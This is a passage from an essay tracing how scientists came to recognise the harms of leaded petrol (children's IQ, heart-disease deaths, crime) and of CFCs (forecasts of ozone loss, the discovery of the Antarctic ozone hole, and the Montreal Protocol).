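Seven months was far too short to detect a slow poison. The committee also underestimated how much lead would reach the air. An Ethyl Corporation test had suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine, and from this one member tentatively estimated that street air would contain 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre. A 1961 survey of three American cities found levels of at least 1.4 micrograms, 70 times the estimate. (Kovarik prints this as milligrams, which must be a slip.) Traffic had grown a great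 deal by then, but the estimate was also too low because an engine cannot keep storing most of the lead that passes through it.

The committee knew its evidence was limited. It wrote that longer exposure might eventually cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service let it lapse, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. A British committee cleared leaded petrol in 1930 after taking advice from the industry's main expert, Robert Kehoe. By the mid-1930s most American petrol contained lead.

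### Kehoe's threshold argument

Kehoe was a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and ran a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had set up with an initial gift of $130,000. His argument had four steps:

1. Lead is natural in the human body, because people have always taken it in with food and water.
2. The body can cope with it. Intake and excretion settle into a balance.
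3. Lead therefore does harm only above a threshold.
4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

Kehoe had data for all of this. He found lead in the excreta of factory workers who did not handle the additive. When critics objected that these men breathed the same factory air, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. In Cincinnati he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years while he looked for signs of poisoning. From this work he put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults and 60 for children.

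The second step was partly true. People do excrete most of the lead they swallow, but bone takes up most of what remains and holds it for decades, so lead can build up in the skeleton while the level in the blood stays steady. The threshold also depended on which effects were measured. Kehoe was looking for symptoms that a doctor would notice during an examination, and the threshold for those might not apply to subtler effects. The first and last steps rested on the assumption that the Mexican villagers showed what people are like without industrial lead.

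### How Patterson removed the baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was working out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. To get a usable result, he had to develop much stricter ways of keeping samples clean. He then realised that earlier scientists had mistaken this contamination for the natural background level of lead.

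In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson argued that scientists should call modern people's lead levels "typical" rather than "normal", and keep "natural" for levels before mining and industry. Kehoe's villagers had typical levels in this sense. Patterson and his colleagues calculated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, and lead in old Greenland ice confirmed that the pollution was recent.

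An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affected Kehoe's comparisons. Factory workers carry 40 units of lead, his comparison group carries 20, and a person without industrial lead would carry almost none. If harm rises in proportion to dose, the comparison detects only about half of the harm to the workers and none of the harm to the comparison group, which appears healthy.

Patterson suspected that typical lead levels hurt people, and wrote of "severe chronic lead insult", but he had not shown this because he had measured lead, not illness. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called its inferences naive and recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish it. The two men testified a week apart at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said there was no evidence that the additive had endangered public health. Patterson said that the response to a poison is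 continuous, with classical lead poisoning at one extreme. He lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked his department to dismiss him.

### Lead in children's teeth

Researchers had trouble testing Patterson's suspicion because lead in blood mainly reflects the last month or two of exposure. A seven-year-old with little lead in her blood may have had a lot of it at two, when children often put things in their mouths. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, instead measured lead in milk teeth, which store it as they grow. He collected teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, and in 1979 he reported a close comparison of 58 children with high lead and 100 with low lead. None had symptoms of lead poisoning. After he allowed for differences such as the parents' education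 and IQ, the high-lead children scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests. In the larger group, the more lead children had in their teeth, the more likely their teachers were to describe them as distractible or disorganised.

A five-point fall in average IQ has a large effect at the extremes, even though the industry dismissed the loss as small and it may be small for one child. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and about 2.3% score above 130. If the average falls to 95, about 4.8% score below 70 and about 1.0% score above 130.

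A more serious objection was that poor families tend to live in old housing and near busy roads, so their children may have more lead in their bodies and, for other reasons, lower scores. Needleman adjusted for this, but such adjustments are never complete. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and advisers to the EPA rejected the charge. A federal inquiry followed in 1991, at the suggestion of a law firm that represented Ethyl. Reviewers found mistakes in how he had described his methods but no misconduct. (This account is Needleman's own, from the European Environment Agency's chapter, but Kovarik reports the same outcome.) The best reason to believe his result is that researchers in other countries obtained similar ones. Even so, in 1988 a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council still said that nobody could conclude that ordinary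 urban exposure was definitely harmful.

### What happened when the lead came out

The United States began to remove lead from petrol partly to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers used these to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required much cleaner exhaust, but lead ruins them, so new cars from 1975 on needed unleaded fuel. The EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, holding that the agency could act to prevent harm without first proving that harm had occurred.

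Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The average child's blood lead was 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans over the same period, which accounts for some of the fall. Kehoe had argued that people took in far more lead from food and drink than from the air. But lead from exhaust also settles on soil and crops and in household dust, so counting only what people breathed understated petrol's share.

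Researchers now had something that Kehoe never had, a large group of children with little lead in their blood. Lanphear and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies in four countries or territories. The curve that fitted best was logarithmic. The IQ points lost between two blood levels are roughly 2.7 × ln(higher level ÷ lower level), which gives these results:

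| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | IQ points lost | Points lost per microgram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The first few micrograms of lead do the most damage, whereas if there were a threshold they would do none. Most of the lost IQ was therefore in ordinary children whom doctors had considered safe.

Bowers and Beck, two consultants, argued in 2006 that a curve of this shape can arise purely from the statistics, because IQ follows a bell curve and blood lead has a long upper tail. Lanphear's group had run a check that doesn't assume a logarithm, fitting a straight line to the children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms. They found a loss of about three IQ points per microgram in this group, compared with less than 0.2 in the other children. The low-lead group had only 103 children, so the exact slope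 is very uncertain. The logarithmic formula must also fail near zero, where it gives an infinite loss.

The formula implies that the fall from 13.7 to 2.0 micrograms raised the average American child's IQ by about five points. Needleman and Gee quote a gain of 5–6 points from the World Health Organization, but the 2002 study behind that figure, by Grosse and colleagues, gives a range of 2.2 to 4.7.

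As the evidence accumulated, US health officials lowered the blood level at which they recommend action for a child:

| Date | Action level (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 60 |
| Early 1970s | 40 |
| 1975 | 30 |
| 1985 | 25 |
| 1991 | 10 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3.5 |

The level has fallen by a factor of 17, but this is not a revision factor, because it compares doses rather than amounts of harm. The meaning of the number also changed in 2012, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced its level of concern with a statistical cut-off, the level that only the top 2.5% of young American children exceed. The agency lowered the number again in 2021 because children's blood lead had fallen. Similarly, the British government chose an action level of 25 in 1982 after a survey had shown that nearly everyone was already below it.

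### Deaths from heart disease

For most of this history, researchers who worried about low levels of lead focused on children. Evidence about adults came from comparing blood results in American health surveys with later deaths. *Blood Lead Levels and Death from All Causes, Cardiovascular Disease, and Cancer* (Schober, Mirel and colleagues, 2006) followed 9,757 adults aged 40 or over. Those with 5–9 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood were about 24% more likely to die during the study than those with less than 5. The increase was similar for deaths from heart disease and from cancer. Lead is not known to be a major cause of cancer, so the cancer result may mean that some effect of smoking or poverty remained in the data.

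Worldwide estimates have since risen a great deal. Most come from the Global Burden of Disease project, run by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The highest comes from a 2023 study by Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, partly funded by the World Bank.

| Estimate | Deaths from lead in one year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease 2010 | 0.67 million | Blood pressure |
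| Global Burden of Disease 2019 | 0.85 million | Blood pressure |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, for 2019 | 5.5 million | All routes to heart disease, from blood lead |
| Global Burden of Disease 2021 (preliminary) | 1.57 million | Revised by IHME |
| IHME-led study, for 2023 | 3.5 million | All routes to heart disease, from bone lead |

Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's estimate of cardiovascular deaths from lead exposure in 2019 was about 6.5 times IHME's. Their range was wide, from 2.3 to 8.3 million deaths, according to Healio (2023).

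The biggest difference is which routes from lead to death the researchers count. IHME originally counted only deaths from higher blood pressure. But lead may also harden and clog the arteries, as WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure...* (2023) explains. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana included every route by using the overall relation between blood lead and heart deaths observed in American data.

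The estimated death toll depends heavily on how much lead is assumed to raise the risk of dying of cardiovascular disease. If lead makes people 50% more likely to die of it, then 50 of every 150 such deaths are due to lead, or one in three. If it makes them only 5% more likely, the share is 5 in 105, or just under one in 20. Nearly 20 million people die of cardiovascular disease each year, so lead causes more than six million of those deaths under the first assumption and about one million under the second. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's curve gives an excess risk of about 50% at a blood lead level of 5 micrograms per decilitre, which is close to the average in poorer countries. Counting only lead's effect on blood pressure gives a far lower excess risk, because doubling blood lead raises blood pressure by only about one millimetre of mercury.

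Michael Brauer, who led IHME's work on lead for 2019, told WYSO that he questioned the 5.5 million figure, though he agreed that deaths among adults deserved more attention. IHME's own estimate has since risen much of the way towards that figure. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* describes the new study, which used data on more than 42,000 American adults. A person with 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone had a 16% higher risk of cardiovascular death than someone with pre-industrial levels, and at 25 micrograms the risk was 41% higher. These results moved lead from 18th to eighth among the leading risk factors for death.

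Critics think the American data behind the high estimates are out of date. According to Consumer Reports, Lanphear and colleagues used blood samples from 1988 to 1994 when they estimated in 2018 that lead caused 256,000 cardiovascular deaths a year in the United States. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension* (Rajzer, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the European Society of Hypertension, cites a newer analysis of 34,806 people who gave blood samples between 1999 and 2020. That analysis attributes 53,878 cardiovascular deaths a year to lead at the start of that period and 7,539 at the end.

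Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the danger comes from the lead in a person's blood now or from lifetime intake. If current lead matters most, deaths should fall soon after exposure does, and estimates based on old blood samples overstate today's deaths. If lifetime intake matters most, a low blood level in a 70-year-old today understates her risk, because she grew up when leaded petrol was common. People whose blood was tested recently have also been followed for less time, so some deaths caused by lead may not have happened yet. Short follow-up hid cancers among asbestos workers in the same way.

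Another dispute is over which blood lead level should count as zero. *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure updated according to present-day blood lead levels*, a 2022 critique, argues that it is unfeasible for everyone to get down to 1 microgram per decilitre, as the 2018 estimate assumed. This objection is more about policy than harm, because lead can cause a death that no government could have prevented. But the choice of zero changes the estimated total, especially if risk rises steeply at low doses.

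The two sides interpret the same result differently. In the older American data, adjusting for blood pressure hardly changed the link between lead and death. Rajzer and colleagues think lead harms the heart mainly by raising blood pressure, so this result surprises them and makes them doubt the link. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's supporters see it as what one would expect if lead also damages arteries directly. Rajzer's group also cites a study of 234 new workers at battery-recycling plants, whose blood lead tripled in two years with no rise in blood pressure. But the workers' average age was 28, and two years is a short time for heart disease to develop. The International Lead Association, a trade body, funded the study.

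Better evidence comes from lead exposure that has little to do with how people live. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* reviews studies of this kind. The economists Hollingsworth and Rudik used American racetracks, where cars kept burning leaded fuel long after ordinary drivers had stopped. Extra lead from the races was associated with 37 more cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people, above a baseline of 1,845. Scaled up to the average blood lead in poorer countries, this effect would double the risk of death, which is more than Larsen and Sánchez-Triana assumed. But the scaling multiplies the measured effect by 50 and assumes that risk rises linearly with blood lead over the whole range, so it shows only that the high estimate is possible. The review found only two studies of this kind on adult deaths, compared with 11 on children's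 test scores.

Most of the people counted in the worldwide totals live in poorer countries, but the dose-response curves come from the United States. Many countries also have little or no data on blood lead, so researchers have to estimate it. A toll in the millions is plausible, but it is not yet clear whether it is closer to two million or five million.

Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points in 2019, an average of 5.9 per child in low- and middle-income countries. IHME's figures had counted only losses large enough to cause intellectual disability, so they missed almost all of this. Researchers are still studying other possible harms. The University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Cumulative lead exposure linked to increased Alzheimer's and dementia risk* reports a study suggesting that 18% of new American dementia cases may be linked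 to lead. That is one observational result, and nobody has tested it as thoroughly as the effect on IQ.

### How much of the harm came from petrol

All the worldwide figures above are for lead from every source, including paint, water pipes, glazed pots, adulterated spices and the recycling of car batteries. Neither 3.5 nor 5.5 million is therefore the toll of leaded petrol alone. The IHME-led study names past petrol use as a main cause of the long-term burden but does not divide the deaths by source.

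Estimates for petrol alone are rougher. The Nation (2000) calculated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, but this counts children above a certain blood lead level, not injuries. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each, and about six each for those born in the late 1960s. They attributed most of this to petrol, and used petrol sales to estimate children's blood lead in the years before national surveys began. In 2011 the UN Environment Programme publicised an estimate that removing lead from petrol was preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year. That is more than the Global Burden of Disease project then attributed to lead from all sources, although the two figures use different baselines.

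### Lead and crime

The same UN estimate included 58 million fewer crimes a year. Lead can make children more impulsive, and in several countries violent crime rose and fell about 20 years after the use of leaded petrol did. The economist Jessica Reyes (2007) compared American states where children's exposure had fallen at different speeds. She found that a 10% fall in childhood lead exposure cut violent crime by about 8%, an effect large enough to explain much of the drop in the 1990s.

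Later work found a smaller effect on crime. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The lead-crime hypothesis*, pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with large effects were more likely to be published. After they corrected for it, a 10% fall in lead was associated with a fall in crime of only about 0.9%. They calculated that the fall in lead accounts for 7–28% of the decline in American homicides. Lead probably does increase crime, but this is one harm that early estimates overstated.

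### The end of leaded petrol and the four dates

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996, and the European Union banned most of it in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

| | Children's intelligence | Deaths from heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | mid-1930s | mid-1930s |
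| First credible warning | 1925 (slow poisoning of the public); 1979 (lost IQ) | early 2000s |
| Acceptance | 1977–91 | 2023, with the number still disputed |
| First binding restriction | early 1970s | none on these grounds |

The table omits the city and state bans of 1924 because they soon lapsed. Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country to regulate lead in petrol, and Germany lowered its limit in 1972. Governments began to act before Needleman published, and before most scientific bodies accepted that typical lead levels lowered IQ. The American Heart Association recognised lead as a risk factor for heart disease in a 2023 statement, by which time almost no one was selling leaded petrol. The deaths will continue for some time because bone releases lead slowly. IHME's researchers estimate that the average amount of lead in people's bones worldwide did not peak until about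 2001.

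## CFCs: forecasts of ozone loss fell until the ozone hole was found

Thomas Midgley's best-known invention after leaded petrol was CFCs, a family of gases that seemed harmless. They are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn or react with other chemicals, and they have no direct effect on health. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel hair spray, clean electronics and put the bubbles in plastic foam, as the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* explained in 1986. In 1973 James Lovelock, a British scientist who had measured traces of CFCs in the air, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he later found this to be completely wrong.

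Lovelock was right about the air that people breathe. The danger was about 30 kilometres up, and CFCs got there because they were inert.

### How an inert gas reaches the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres above the ground. Ozone absorbs more than 99% of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that every 1% loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Most forecasts about CFCs estimated the loss of ozone but not the resulting harm.

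Few of the gases that people release reach the stratosphere. Rain washes out those that dissolve in water, and hydroxyl (OH), a highly reactive molecule, breaks up many of the others. Neither process removes CFCs. Short-wavelength ultraviolet light can split them, but the ozone layer absorbs that light before it reaches the lower atmosphere, so a CFC molecule stays intact until it drifts above most of the ozone. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Rowland 1991) puts the average lifetimes of the two main CFCs at 75 and 110 years.

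Because these gases last so long, most of their effect comes late. Suppose a gas lasts 100 years on average and factories release a million tons of it a year. The air holds about 9.5 million tons after ten years and 63 million after a century, and the total levels off at 100 million. If the factories then stop releasing it, more than a third of the gas will still be in the air 100 years later.

### The chlorine cycle

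F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who joined his research group in 1973, worked out what happens to CFCs in the stratosphere:

1. Ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC: CCl₃F + light → Cl + CCl₂F
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

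Sunlight constantly splits ozone into an ordinary oxygen molecule and a single oxygen atom. That atom normally joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone again, so no ozone is lost. When chlorine monoxide reacts with the atom instead, that ozone does not re-form, and the chlorine is freed to destroy another ozone molecule. Rowland estimates that an average chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

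Two other reactions interrupt the cycle by binding chlorine in compounds that do not destroy ozone. Chlorine atoms react with methane to make hydrogen chloride (HCl), and chlorine monoxide joins nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) to make chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Sunlight and hydroxyl later release the chlorine. To forecast the loss of ozone, scientists had to calculate how much of the chlorine was free at any time. That amount depended on the speeds of many reactions that they had measured badly or not at all.

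Molina and Rowland's paper appeared in Nature in June 1974 and passed "almost unnoticed", Rowland (1987) recalled. In September they took five copies of a 150-page version to an American Chemical Society meeting. A press conference there made the subject national news, and within weeks they had to send out about 250 more copies.

### Ten years of forecasts

Later accounts disagree about what the two chemists first predicted. Some give an eventual loss of 7–13%, and the Los Angeles Times gave 20–30%. Their paper in Nature gives no percentage for CFCs. In the long version, published as *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment* (1975), Rowland and Molina calculated that CFCs had already destroyed about 1% of the ozone and would destroy 15 or 20% if releases continued indefinitely at the same rate. They added that if people waited for a visible loss before stopping the releases, the loss would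 keep growing for some time and last a century or more.

The table compares the main published forecasts with those of a single model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. All are forecasts of the eventual ozone loss if CFC releases stay constant.

| Year | Published forecast | Livermore model |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 15–20% (Rowland and Molina) | 14% |
| 1976 | 7.5% (National Research Council) | |
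| 1977 | | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% (National Research Council) | 19% |
| 1981 | 5–9% (World Meteorological Organization, WMO) | 5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% (National Research Council) | |
| 1984 | 2–4% (National Research Council) | 4% |
| 1985 | 5–9% (NASA and WMO) | 7% |

The published forecasts assumed slightly different rates of CFC release, but the Livermore group used 1974 production every time. Its forecasts changed because scientists had remeasured known reactions or found new ones. Johnston and colleagues attribute most of the changes after 1977 to reactions that make or remove hydroxyl. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. It also turns nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind chlorine. Both effects increase ozone loss from CFCs, so the forecast loss rose when a new measurement raised the calculated amount of hydroxyl about 25 kilometres up, and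 fell when one lowered it. The forecast loss from supersonic aircraft moved in the opposite direction. In 1985 Johnston's panel was still asking for measurements of hydroxyl at those heights.

Published forecasts of ozone loss fell by a factor of about five between 1979 and 1984. But the whole series of forecasts gives no reason to expect a trend in either direction, and the Los Angeles Times called it "sheer coincidence" that most of the better measurements had lowered the forecast. Agreement among scientists was also weak evidence that the forecasts were right. Physics Today reported in October 1975 that the various groups' results agreed within a factor of about two, but a wrong reaction rate would have skewed all of them.

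Johnston's panel tried to measure the uncertainty. One group ran its model about 100 times, picking each reaction rate at random from its likely range of error. For a future with much more chlorine, the central forecast was an ozone loss of 7.7%, and the range of one standard deviation ran from 1.9% to 13.5%. The results had a longer tail towards large losses. The group left out two runs with extremely large losses, both because they would have distorted the statistics and because they contained far less nitrogen than the real stratosphere.

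The panel knew that this exercise covered only the reactions already in the model. It listed reactions that were missing "because no one has thought of them yet" as a separate problem. These correspond to the undiscovered heart disease in the varnish example.

### What the forecasts held constant

Production was rising, and Donald Wuebbles, who ran the Livermore model, called the assumption that it was constant "silly". He said output had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years, a rate that would double it in just over seven years. A 1985 report for the EPA predicted that ozone would fall by 26% by 2075 if production grew by 2.5% a year, and by as much as 60% by the middle of the century if it grew by 4.5%. Many scientists thought the report's projections were too high. Nobody knew total world production, because the Soviet Union and its allies had never published their figures.

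A small forecast change in total ozone could also mask large changes at different altitudes. In the 1985 models, steady CFC releases eventually removed more than half of the ozone at 40 kilometres, but extra ozone formed lower down and made up for most of the loss. One of Wuebbles's calculations gave an overall loss of only 2%, the net result of a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10% gain in the lower stratosphere, where there is more ozone. Rising methane and carbon dioxide reduced the net loss further, and in one model turned it into a tiny gain. A forecast like this is the small difference between a large loss and a large gain, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal.

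The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the National Research Council's forecast of ozone loss was 7.5% and nobody had measured any loss. CFC substitutes for spray cans were easy to find, and the government left refrigeration and other uses for later. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, put further EPA rules on hold, and companies relaxed their search for substitutes. By 1984 the threat looked minor to most people who had heard of it.

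### How scientists found the hole

Joseph Farman's group at the British Antarctic Survey had ozone readings going back to 1957 from Halley, a station on the Antarctic coast. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The average for October, during the Antarctic spring, fell from about 310 units in the station's first decade to less than 200 by 1984. Farman distrusted the low readings at first. After they had continued for several years, he published them in May 1985 and pointed to CFCs as the cause.

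NASA had been mapping ozone from its Nimbus 7 satellite since 1978 but did not find the hole first. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, explains that NASA's software kept the low readings, contrary to the usual story that it threw them away as errors. The software put a warning flag on any reading below 180 units, because nobody had seen a value under 200 before 1983 and the calibration did not extend that low.

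In August 1984 a NASA team began processing satellite data for October 1983 and noticed a large increase in flags. The scientists suspected the instrument and looked for ground readings to compare. The South Pole station was the only one in Antarctica whose current data were public, and it had reported about 300 units, a normal amount. That figure was wrong because the station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, as the South Pole group announced in 1986. Despite the conflicting figure, the NASA team came to believe its own data. By December 1984 it had submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

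Some of those involved remember it differently. Donald Heath, who was responsible for another ozone instrument on the same satellite, told the Los Angeles Times that his group had thought the instrument was faulty until they discovered Farman's paper. Farman complained in a later interview that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody at NASA had received a message about it. But the Prague summary predates Farman's paper, so at least one NASA team had found the hole independently.

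Other researchers also had evidence of the ozone loss. Shigeru Chubachi measured very low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in the spring of 1982 and showed the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. Martin Heimann, commenting on Gavin's post, writes that people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration. Chubachi's results appeared in print in December 1984, and few scientists noticed. Farman's group had written to NASA in October 1983. Lambright says it received no reply, but Gavin's post reproduces one. Gavin blames poor communication between groups more than faith in software, and thinks one of the other groups would soon have reported the hole if Farman had not.

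### The missing reactions

None of the models had predicted the hole, and they could not reproduce it afterwards. Most of the loss was between 14 and 24 kilometres up, where chlorine should have been in inactive compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Chlorine's usual ozone-destroying cycle also needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce when the sun is low. Some scientists therefore thought that winds had lifted ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected the solar cycle.

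The answer was chemistry on the surface of clouds. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, seals off the air over Antarctica, which gets colder and colder in the dark. At about −78°C, nitric acid and water freeze into tiny particles, and a few degrees lower ice forms on them. On these surfaces, the two compounds that hold most of the chlorine react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

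The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud, which takes away the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, and the first sunlight of spring splits it into atoms. A different cycle then begins:

1. Two chlorine atoms destroy two ozone molecules: 2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂
2. The two molecules of chlorine monoxide join: ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
3. Sunlight breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms: Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂

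These reactions turn two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen without needing single oxygen atoms. The second step requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to meet, so doubling their number makes it four times as fast, and a fivefold increase makes it 25 times as fast. Total chlorine in the lower air rose about fivefold between 1950 and 1990. This helps explain why the ozone loss came on so suddenly.

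In 1974 Molina and Rowland pointed out that they had considered only reactions between gases and that almost nothing was known about particles. By 1984 modellers had tried adding reactions on particle surfaces and found that these could greatly increase the forecast ozone loss. But according to Rowland, the conventional wisdom was that only one in 100,000 or a million collisions with ice would have any effect, which was too few to matter. When chemists did the experiments, they found that between one in 100 and one in ten did. The untested guess had distorted the forecasts more than all the known errors in the measured rates.

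### The flights of 1987

The chemist Susan Solomon led an American expedition to Antarctica in August 1986. When it ended, she told reporters that she suspected a chemical process had caused the ozone hole. Supporters of the wind theory objected that the evidence was too weak. The next year NASA sent two research aircraft to Punta Arenas in Chile, and they made 25 flights over Antarctica in August and September.

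In *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, a report from a scientific meeting in May 1988, Zurer calls a measurement by James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard the most convincing. They put an instrument for chlorine monoxide on a plane that flew into the hole, and found about 500 times as much of the gas as at similar heights over the middle latitudes. Ozone was almost unchanged when the polar night ended. Within three weeks of sunlight it had dropped, but only in the region where chlorine monoxide was high.

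Winds do not easily explain that timing. Rising air might bring in less ozone, but that would not explain why ozone disappeared exactly where the chlorine monoxide was. Scientists who had argued for a natural cause a year earlier conceded. Zurer adds that the 1986 expedition had collected all the essential data, so some of the extra year was spent persuading people.

### Losses in the north

The hole covered about a fifteenth of the Earth's surface, and hardly anyone lives under it. Whether ozone was also falling over Europe and North America was a separate question, and the first estimate was too high. Heath had told the EPA in 1981 that his satellite data showed a 1% loss worldwide, and by 1985 the satellite record suggested a loss of about 1% a year. NASA and other agencies set up an Ozone Trends Panel of more than 100 scientists to check this. *Introduction*, by Watson, Albritton and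 colleagues, reports that sunlight had slowly damaged a metal plate used to calibrate the satellite instruments, and that earlier analysts had not corrected for this properly. The panel therefore rejected the larger satellite trend.

The panel then reanalysed the readings from ground stations and found a smaller loss that was still greater than the models had predicted. For winter in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, most models gave a fall of 0.8–2.0% between 1969 and 1986, but the measured fall was 2.3–6.2%. The midpoints give a revision factor of about three, which is a fair comparison because both ranges cover nearly the same region, season and years. Averaged over the whole year, the measured loss was only 1.7–3.0%, which the panel considered broadly consistent with the models.

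Analysts had missed the winter loss partly because the models predicted similar losses in every season. Ozone varies less from year to year in summer, so analysts looking for a trend gave the summer readings more weight. That was sensible if the models were right, but it hid the largest losses, which came in winter. Rowland shows that at Arosa in Switzerland, where records go back to 1931, average ozone was lower after 1970 in every month, especially from November to March.

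The panel had discarded data from some stations and retroactively corrected data from others when operators had changed or recalibrated an instrument. Wayne Evans of Canada's atmospheric service, one of the panel's critics, called these changes scientifically unacceptable. The panel said the northern losses might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. It was much surer about Antarctica, where it held chlorine from human activity mainly responsible.

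### A treaty before full proof

More than 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before Farman published. It committed them to research but contained no limits. The Montreal Protocol, which set limits, followed on 16 September 1987. That same day, a NASA plane flew into the hole and recorded some of the clearest evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone, but the negotiators signed without that evidence. They knew that forecasts showed a moderate loss if production stayed constant, that production was growing, and that the cause of the hole was still in dispute.

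The Montreal Protocol froze consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989 and required cuts of 20% by 1993 and another 30% by 1998. These limits would not have closed the hole. Peter Usher of the UN Environment Programme told Zurer that the hole had formed with about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere and that the protocol would let that level rise to 6 or 7. Governments later tightened the protocol until it banned nearly all production of CFCs.

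DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had argued since the 1970s that governments should wait for more research. In 1986 it supported an international limit, but in early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not show a need for drastic cuts. The Trends Panel announced its results in mid-March, and within two weeks DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

### Recovery

The WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if present policies continue. Levels of ozone-destroying gases in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the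 way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, lists the full 2026 assessment as due on 31 December.

The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst, the Antarctic was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). One small hole is not strong evidence of recovery, because weather strongly affects the hole in any single year. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaties, links the 2026 hole to a strong and persistent polar vortex. Scientists need long records to separate recovery from the effects of weather, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

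The treaty also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

### The four dates

| | Gradual worldwide loss | Ozone hole |
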